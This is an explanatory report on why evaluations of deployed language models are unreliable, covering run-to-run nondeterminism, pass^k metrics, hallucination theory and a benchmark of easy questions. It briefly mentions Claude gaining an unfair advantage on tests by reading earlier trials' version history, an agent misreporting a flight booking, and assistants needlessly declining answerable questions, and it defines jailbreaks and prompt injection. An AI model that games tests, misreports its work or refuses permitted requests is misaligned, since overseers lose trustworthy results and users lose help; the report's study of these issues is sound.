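# Adversarial inputs and inconsistent outputs as obstacles to reliable evaluation of language models in production

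## What an evaluation of a deployed language model tries to establish

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then train it on sample answers and people's preferences between answers so that it replies like an assistant. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service chats, search tools and programs that write software, and use tests to judge whether the answers are good and safe enough for the public.

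Inconsistent outputs and adversarial inputs both weaken that judgement. A model may answer a question well once, then get it wrong the next time or when a customer words it a little differently. People can also craft inputs that cause failures no test covered. Methods for dealing with either problem are still new. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking for comments on draft guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

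### From prompt to answer

When a customer types a question into a product, the model usually receives a system prompt before the customer's text, or user's prompt. The system prompt contains the company's standing instructions, such as "You are a support assistant for a shoe shop. Be brief. Do not discuss competitors." NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, which matters a good deal for security.

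The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every token that could come next. If the text ends with "Your parcel should arrive on", the model might give "Tuesday" 60%, "Wednesday" 25%, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 15%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. When the temperature is near zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often, so the answers vary more.

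Nothing in this loop checks a statement against the facts. A model can therefore produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources, such as a 60-day return period when the shop's own page gives 30. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But a company needs to know how often they occur in order to plan for them.

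Many products now use language models as agents, which act over many steps by using tools. An agent might look up an order, read the result and issue a refund. Software called the harness carries the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, and a mistake at one step can grow in later steps.

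### A test as a sample

An evaluation runs a model on chosen inputs and grades the outputs so that evaluators can infer how the model will behave in use. Each independent attempt is called a trial. A trial may be a single prompt, a whole agent run or an entire attack campaign, so a figure like "1,000 trials" means little unless the report says what counts as one. Trials can also easily lose their independence. For example, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

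A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether each output is good or bad. Many evaluations use more than one kind. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within 100 dollars and resolved the ticket, while a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The guide also separates the end state from the agent's own account of it, because an agent may confirm a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

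The grades describe only the model's answers in the test, but the company wants to know how the model will perform on questions nobody has tried yet. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models may therefore show a significant difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

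More questions of the same kind narrow that uncertainty, but they help with only the first of three conditions that Kaur (2026) sets out for the inference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent those the system will receive in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items, so that a pass reflects more than having learned to pass. On the second condition, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a test of a customer-facing product approximate real use in prompt format, style of interaction and task complexity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, produced this guidance for outside evaluators.

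Anthropic advises teams to begin an evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Such a set helps catch old faults when they return, but its score is a poor estimate of how often ordinary customers get a bad answer, because the team picked tasks where something had already gone wrong.

A failure rate, the share of trials with a bad output, depends on where the inputs come from and how the outputs are graded, so it is easy to misread when quoted without that information. Kaur similarly argues that the rate of harmful output changes when testers elicit or score outputs differently, even if the model stays the same.

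### Three questions behind one score

If an evaluation finds that 90% of answers were good, that figure directly reflects only the assistant's average quality. A reader may also take it to mean that the assistant handles a given task every time and that it will keep working well when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) illustrates repeatability with an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time. The agent is not reliable at that task, because any given attempt may fail. Two models with identical accuracy can differ in repeatability. If a model fails on a fixed set of tasks, its owner can identify them and repair them or pass them to staff, which isn't possible when the model fails on different tasks in each run.

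In NIST's data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Although the averages don't show it, on the table problems the models' results on any single question were more consistent than on the logic questions, and more of the variation was between questions.

How much repeatability matters depends on the use. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person, who can catch its errors, but too low for one that works alone. Separately from accuracy, their study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), measures an agent's consistency, its stability when conditions change, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how severe its failures are. They mention a New York City government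 chatbot that gave illegal business advice as one of several systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use.

Behaviour under attack differs even more from average behaviour, because attackers, unlike customers, search for the model's weak spots and can reuse any they find. A system might fail once in a million ordinary conversations and still fail nearly every time for someone who has found the right wording.

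*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds this separation into its design. It defines ordinary safety evaluation as measuring whether a system produces harmful output, and jailbreak evaluation as measuring how well the safeguards against such output hold under pressure. The benchmark uses the same hazards, graders and grading criteria in both conditions and treats the drop in safety as a separate quantity, the Resilience Gap. It also warns that a system can do well simply by being trained to reject anything that looks like an attack, including harmless requests. Training a product this way would lower its average quality, so a company needs both measurements from the same version of the product.

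Much of the literature addresses only part of what an evaluation tries to establish. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their study, and the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-team testing. Both choices are reasonable, but a good result under either method does not show how well a model resists attack.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

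Three measures quantify the difference between average quality and repeatability. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and it suits tasks such as coding, where a program can check the results and keep a good one. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for jobs such as customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt.

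Two hypothetical assistants take a four-question test repeatedly. Assistant A always gets the same three questions right and the fourth wrong. Assistant B has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant B | 75% | 98% | 42% |

For B, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. A's figures do not change with repetition, because its failures are fixed. Anthropic, which uses the same 75% in its guide, describes pass@k as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to zero by ten attempts. That is a fair description of B but not of A, and real systems lie somewhere between the two. The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be wide.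 *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a pass@20 of 94% and a pass^20 of 18% for the model Kimi-K3 on business tasks.

Testers do not know the true chances and have to estimate them from repeated runs. If a task runs n times and succeeds c times, with n at least as large as k, Yao and colleagues use

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

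and average the results over all tasks. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The second takes the share of groups in which every run failed and subtracts it from one. With eight runs of one of B's questions and six successes, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Over many such batches of eight runs the estimates average out at the true 42%. Cubing the observed share of successes looks simpler, but on average it gives too high a figure. When k is 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, the ordinary score.

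Pass^k also depends on what varies between attempts. In *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer and makes the same underlying request in newly generated wording each time, so pass^k reflects changes in the conversation as well as the agent's tendency to give different outputs for the same input.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

A crafted input, or adversarial input, is text, an image or other content that someone designs to make a model fail. A jailbreak is a crafted input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who might, for example, present a request for dangerous instructions as role-play.

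In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. The victim may therefore be a customer who did nothing unusual. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions. Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind.

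Red teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red team may use jailbreaks, prompt injections or any other input that seems likely to work. If the team observes no failure, it has a null result. Kaur calculates that the weight of such a result as evidence can be large or close to zero.

### An invented customer-service assistant

An imaginary online shoe shop has a customer-service assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day. The assistant can read the shop's help pages and customers' e-mails, look up orders and issue refunds. Before launch, the shop ran it once on each of 500 test questions, and a grader marked 450 answers good and 50 bad, a score of 90%. A red team then tried to break the assistant and observed no failure.

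If the 90% carried over exactly to live traffic, the assistant would give about 10,000 bad answers a day. Whether it carries over depends on how the shop chose its 500 questions. Because each question ran only once, two very different assistants could also have got the same score. One gets the same 50 questions wrong every time, so the shop can rewrite the help pages behind them. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question, so its 50 failures show only what went wrong that day. If three customers ask it the same question, the chance that all of them get a good answer is 73%. The red team's clean report does not help the shop tell which assistant it has, because the team was looking for inputs that break the assistant and had no reason to ask an ordinary question about returns three times.

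## Why the same question gets different answers

Suppose three customers ask a shoe shop's AI assistant the same question about returns, word for word. They may get different answers because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the shop turns off this randomness, the answers may still differ, because the chips running the model round numbers differently depending on how busy the server is. The model may also receive text that the customers didn't type and that changes from day to day.

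### Sampling and temperature

For each token that could come next, the model computes a raw score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature enters it as a number that divides every score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability that results. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores, and one above 1 shrinks them. If only three tokens could follow "Your parcel should arrive on", the probabilities might be:

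| Next token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 99.98% | 81% | 60% | 47% |
| Wednesday | 0.02% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Thursday | under 0.001% | 5% | 15% | 23% |

At temperature 1, two customers get the same day about 45% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²), compared with 68% at temperature 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

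Much of this variation is harmless, such as different wording in a greeting. It matters when the token being sampled states a fact, such as the number of days in a return period.

A program generates the draws from a starting number, the seed, so they are not truly random, and the same seed always gives the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that an operator can therefore reproduce a sampled answer by fixing the seed, the model, the input, the method of picking tokens and the numerical conditions on the machine.

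### Rounding and server load

Even temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice, because the numerical conditions are hard to hold fixed. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1,000, and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

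A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and server traffic can change the order in which the chip adds them. To save time, a server processes waiting requests together in a batch, so the batch size varies with traffic. The programs that carry out each operation on the chip, called kernels, adapt their method to the batch size. With a small batch, part of the chip would sit idle, so a kernel may split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the partial totals. With a large batch, it may add the same terms in one run. The two methods round differently, so the same question can produce different scores.

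Rounding differences usually don't change the output, because the leading token is far ahead. But suppose the assistant has written "You can return your shoes within" and the scores for "30" and "60" are 12.001 and 12.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 is enough to put "60" in front, and greedy decoding picks it. The model then generates the rest of the answer based on a 60-day return period.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then ran them again with about six requests arriving per second, and compared the 512-token answers. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most answers differed again almost immediately.

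A model's text can change without changing its final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding throughout. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Customer-service answers may be less stable because, unlike answers to these mathematics problems, they aren't constrained to a single number.

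### The Thinking Machines experiment

In the September 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to batch size. They sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a model running on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and got 80 distinct answers. When they replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

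The fix slows inference, because a kernel with one fixed method cannot use the fastest method for each batch. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 42 seconds with the new kernels. An earlier, less optimized version took 55 seconds.

A graphics chip runs thousands of threads at once, but the order in which they finish usually does not affect a language model's output. That order can change a total only through an atomic add, an operation in which threads add to a shared total as they finish. As He and colleagues point out, the calculation behind each token usually contains no atomic adds, so the same kernel run twice on the same batch gives exactly the same result. Before their essay, many programmers blamed concurrency for inconsistent answers. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed the essay on a blog,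 had also been led to believe this.

Later work supports them. Gond and colleagues also state that the kernels in this calculation do not use atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) is slightly more cautious, calling such additions uncommon, and treats batch-dependent summation as a central source of the variation. Any server that changes its method with the batch size will have this problem, whether or not it uses graphics chips.

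Repeated runs on an idle server would reveal variation caused by thread timing, but the main cause is server load. A company that tests its assistant at night on a quiet server could therefore see identical answers every time, then different ones in daytime traffic.

### Which probabilities move

Rounding can change which token a model picks only when the top two candidates have nearly equal probabilities, so its effect depends on how often such near-ties occur. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities instead of finished text in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models on three kinds of Nvidia chip and one from Huawei. Each test question shared its batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 randomly chosen exam questions, and they ran every configuration 50 times. They compared probabilities only up to the first point where any run's text differed, so that the preceding words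 were the same in each comparison.

About 90% of the tracked probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, and softmax accounts for the difference. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 50%, and raising one score by 0.1 lifts that token to 52.5%. If one token is 5 points ahead, it has a probability of 99.33%, and the same increase lifts it only to 99.39%.

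The pattern was much the same for all the models and chips, including versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers vary more than others' mainly because those models produce more middling probabilities or longer answers. Rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it changes the probabilities before the software draws from them.

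Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer might estimate how fragile an answer is from a single run by looking for tokens with middling probabilities. That would be useful to the shoe shop, which ran each of its 500 questions only once, but they did not test the idea. They also describe the cause as processes running concurrently on the chip, which sounds like the older explanation. However, they varied the batch, and the movements grew with batch size, as He's account would predict.

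### Text that the customer never sees

Even a server with perfect arithmetic gives different answers if its input changes. Many model providers insert the current date above the system prompt so that the model can answer questions about time, and neither the customer nor the company sees it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this line on nine models, using six standard sets of test questions that did not depend on the date. They repeated the tests with the line set to each day of 2024 and kept everything else fixed. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output.

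| Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing short programs | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The gaps are in percentage points of correct answers. Translation quality also changed with the date. No date was good for models in general, because any two models' results moved in the same direction on only 51% of dates, about as often as expected by chance.

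These are gaps between the best and worst days of a year, so two ordinary days would differ by less. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than batch size, but the evidence for that is weaker because it comes from one model on one set of questions. In that test, the spread in accuracy relative to its average was 0.78% across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes.

A commercial model's scores can also change from day to day. Researchers sent three sets of multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025, at temperature zero and with an empty system prompt. Scores varied by up to 4 points over the week, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score. Repeating the test only within a single day would therefore have missed the variation.

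As with rounding, the answers that changed were mostly ones where the model did not find one option much more probable than the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen answer had an average probability of 42% on questions where the date changed the answer and 84% where it did not. But a high probability does not guarantee a stable answer. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave the answers that changed an average probability of 89%.

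Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date, or fixing it and reporting it with the results. This suits a benchmark better than a shop, whose assistant may need today's date to tell whether a customer can still return a pair of boots. The shop could instead run its tests with several different dates.

A new date is a new input, so this isn't strictly run-to-run inconsistency, although it looks the same to the customer. Hydari and Iqbal list other things that can change out of sight, including the help pages a search step retrieves, stored notes from earlier conversations and the available tools. The provider may also change the service itself.

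### How small differences grow in an agent

A small difference has more chances to matter in an agent, because each action determines what the model reads next. If an agent had a 2% chance of acting differently at any one step, two runs of 20 steps would diverge about a third of the time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of agents repairing faults in real software. In one case, the same agent ran twice at temperature zero on a task that required a small addition to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory,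 read more of the code and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence between repeated runs but did not prevent it. For one agent, runs typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, which is still very early in a run.

Runs also seem more likely to diverge when the model reasons for longer. *LEAP* (2026) compared an agent's ordinary runs with runs that used a technique to speed it up. On planning tasks, where each step took a second or two, 83–96% of the sped-up runs made exactly the same decisions as the ordinary ones. On tasks that used tools, where the model reasoned for 10 to 12 seconds per step, small numerical differences changed at least one decision on most tasks.

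Many differences between answers to the same question are harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order, but their inputs to those tools, such as the wording of a search, varied more. Their final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

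When a model's runs on a task used very similar sequences of tools, 90% of them were correct, compared with 61% when the sequences varied more. Variation in what the agents typed had no clear link to success. For a refund agent, this suggests checking whether it looks up the order before paying, and worrying less about how it phrases the search.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and proposes monitoring those steps. But the tasks were short, averaging about two tool calls for easy ones and three for hard ones, so the figure may not apply to agents that work for hours.

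### Repeatable answers and correct answers

An operator who controls the whole system can make a model's output repeatable, but fixed kernels are not enough. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the software that schedules requests and the cache that stores earlier calculations must also behave consistently, because both affect what reaches the kernels. The operator can still use random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a serving program that accepts a seed with each request and repeats the same random draws, even at temperatures above zero.

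Making outputs repeatable slows servers less than it used to, although results from different chips and workloads are not directly comparable. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with about 62% for the original Thinking Machines fix. Operators might still hesitate, because one request can slow down others. When one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer in a test by Gond and colleagues, the server had to handle all 11 the slow way, and its output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own system checks tokens afterwards and redoes only those that fail, so it slows only the requests that need repeatability. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the built-in deterministic modes of two serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin's system, which keeps most of the fast kernels and holds only the choice among them constant, took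 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

A shop that rents its model from a provider usually controls none of this, and Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed does not by itself remove the effects of sharing a server. An agent's environment also varies. A developer can record the results of tool calls and replay them in a test, but in production the data in the order database will have changed.

A repeatable answer can also be wrong. At temperature zero, the assistant may tell every customer that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday when the van is due on Wednesday. On the mathematics problems used by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic mode of one serving program produced identical text at every load and scored 93.63%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.10 on one task in all three of its runs.

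Removing randomness can make results worse. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, although another did about equally well at both settings.

For these reasons Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that identical text is the wrong goal for most businesses. They propose that a company define in advance which properties of a result matter, let the model vary in everything else, and check those properties before the result takes effect. The shop could accept any wording that gives the correct return period, and have a program check every refund against the order before money leaves the account. These checks cover only the properties that someone thought to define, and the paper includes a worked example but no measurements.

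Even a deterministic server is guaranteed to repeat its answer only when the whole input is the same. If one customer asks how to "return" a pair of shoes and another asks how to "send back" a pair, the model receives different inputs and may give different answers.

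## Why a slightly different question can get a wrong or invented answer

A language model usually answers two questions equally well when they look alike to a person. But one answer may be wrong if two candidate answers were nearly equally probable, or if one question involves something the training text rarely covered. Either way, the model writes a fluent reply, and the customer can't easily tell whether it is true.

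### How similar questions differ for a model

Suppose a customer asks whether boots "worn once indoors" can be returned, and the shop's policy doesn't quite answer the question. The model gives "Yes" a score of 2.0 and "No" a score of 2.2. If these are the only two candidates, "No" has a probability of 55%. Another customer writes "tried on at home" instead, which raises the score for "Yes" by 0.4, so "Yes" now has 55%. At temperature zero, the model always answers "No" to the first customer and "Yes" to the second.

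Rounding on the chip can also decide a near-tie, but it changes only the last digits of a score. New wording changes the input to the whole calculation, so it can overturn a larger lead. The changed words can be unrelated to the question, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they altered only the date above the prompt. In a product that searches help pages before answering, new wording can also bring up a different page.

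Two questions can also have the same form but differ in how much training text covers each. Thousands of documents give Albert Einstein's date of birth, while perhaps one gives the date for a little-known shoe designer. A customer who gets a correct answer about Einstein has no reason to expect the model to invent one about the designer.

Some tasks are hard for a model even though they follow a simple rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, but the correct answer is 1. Two other assistants did no better, with answers as high as 7. This is probably because a model reads whole tokens rather than individual letters. These models date from May 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, but questions about spelling and about counting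 letters can still require quite different abilities.

### Rare facts and invented answers

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. When they asked three popular assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

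Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model can produce false statements after this stage even if every sentence it learned from was true. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into true and false.

The sorting test contains true statements from the training text and randomly chosen false ones, in equal parts. To sort them, one looks up the probability that the model gives each statement and accepts it as true if the probability is above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible false statements. Sorting mistakes then translate into writing mistakes. If the test accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the test rejects many true statements, the model has given them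 too little probability. The remainder must go somewhere, and most of the other statements available are false. The result is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the error rate in the sorting test. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

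This bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a group of people might spread its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays for each person. Every statement then falls just below the threshold, so the test rejects them all and is wrong on the true half, an error of 50%. There are 364 false dates for each true one, and $\delta$ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. A yes-or-no question has as many false answers as true ones, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues use separate theorems for that case.

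The training text of a real model includes many birthdays, some of them repeatedly. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model's expected hallucination rate after pretraining, for facts with no pattern behind them, is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. This follows from an old statistical idea called Good–Turing estimation. When many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has no information about those.

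The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, and neither would one that only recited true documents. But pretraining aims to imitate ordinary text, and both models would do that poorly. Later training can move a model away from that aim, in which case $\delta$ may be large and the bound weak.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), which examines an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, points out that a "fact" in that version is whatever the source of the training text contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. If an old web page gave the shop's return period as 60 days and the model repeated it, the definition would count the answer as a fact, even though it would misinform the customer as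 badly as an invented answer.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student whose exam is marked this way should never leave a blank, and a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank has the same incentive to build a model that always answers.

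Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on all 30, gets six right and scores 76, but the score does not show its 24 false answers. If the scoring deducted a point for each false answer, the guessing model would drop to 52 and the abstaining model would stay at 70.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers. They think adding more specialised hallucination tests would do little while dozens of other tests still reward guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three points, the threshold is 75%.

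*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) broadly agrees but separates two kinds of test. On multiple-choice questions, even a blind guess has a positive expected score, so guessing always beats declining. On open questions, a guess helps only if the model has at least some information, because a random string of words is almost never right. Models usually have some information, so the incentive to guess exists in both cases, but it is weaker for obscure facts than the exam comparison suggests.

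Benchmarks may not be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes invented answers to training on people's preferences between answers. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can receive more reward than admitting ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this type of training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. The effect probably depends on whether the people comparing the answers check the facts. If their preferences do matter much, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove only part of the incentive to invent answers.

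The case against benchmarks rests on incentives and doesn't establish how much of any one model's guessing benchmarks cause. Measuring that would require training the same model under both kinds of scoring and comparing the results.

A company can tell its assistant to decline when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models, using 50 test items. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped answering questions they should have declined, but each also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. For the shoe shop, that could mean sending one in ten answerable questions to its staff. The 10% is a rough figure because the test had so few items, but a shop that counts only false answers would miss these unnecessary refusals.

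Graders can miscount admissions of ignorance. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models and stated scoring rules, includes a grading program that looks for phrases such as "not sure" or "unknown" in the first sentence of a reply. The program counts "I'm not sure, but I think it's 30 days" as a refusal to answer, even if 30 days is correct. The study also counts a reply as an abstention if the model runs out of space before it finishes reasoning, so a model can appear more cautious just because its answers were cut short.

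### Humanity's First Exam

The arguments about rare facts do not explain why models also fail on questions that most people find easy. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of such questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). The benchmark tests for run-to-run inconsistency and for variant inconsistency, which is a difference in output quality between inputs that have the same meaning or pose nearly the same task.

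Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no system prompt, web search or ability to run code.

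The main measure, family pass^4, extends the pass^k of Yao and colleagues from one prompt to a whole family. A model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient and requires success at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap.

They tested 18 models. The results for the five best were:

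| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | 100% |
| family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, scoring 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter family pass^4 measure. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the reliability gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

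If Astra's errors were independent, a 97.8% success rate on each answer would mean getting all 16 right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster in a limited number of prompts or families where it fails repeatedly, while it makes no errors in most families.

Family pass^4 alone cannot show whether a model failed because the wording changed. The variations also alter objects and layout, and a model may pass a prompt once and fail the identical prompt the next time. Separating these causes would require running each prompt repeatedly and comparing pairs of prompts that differ only in wording.

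#### How the selection of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues began with simple model mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They added public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 prompts, and used it to identify 23 basic abilities. They wrote new seed questions for each ability so that no model could have seen them in training. Each seed had to be simple, easy for a person to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

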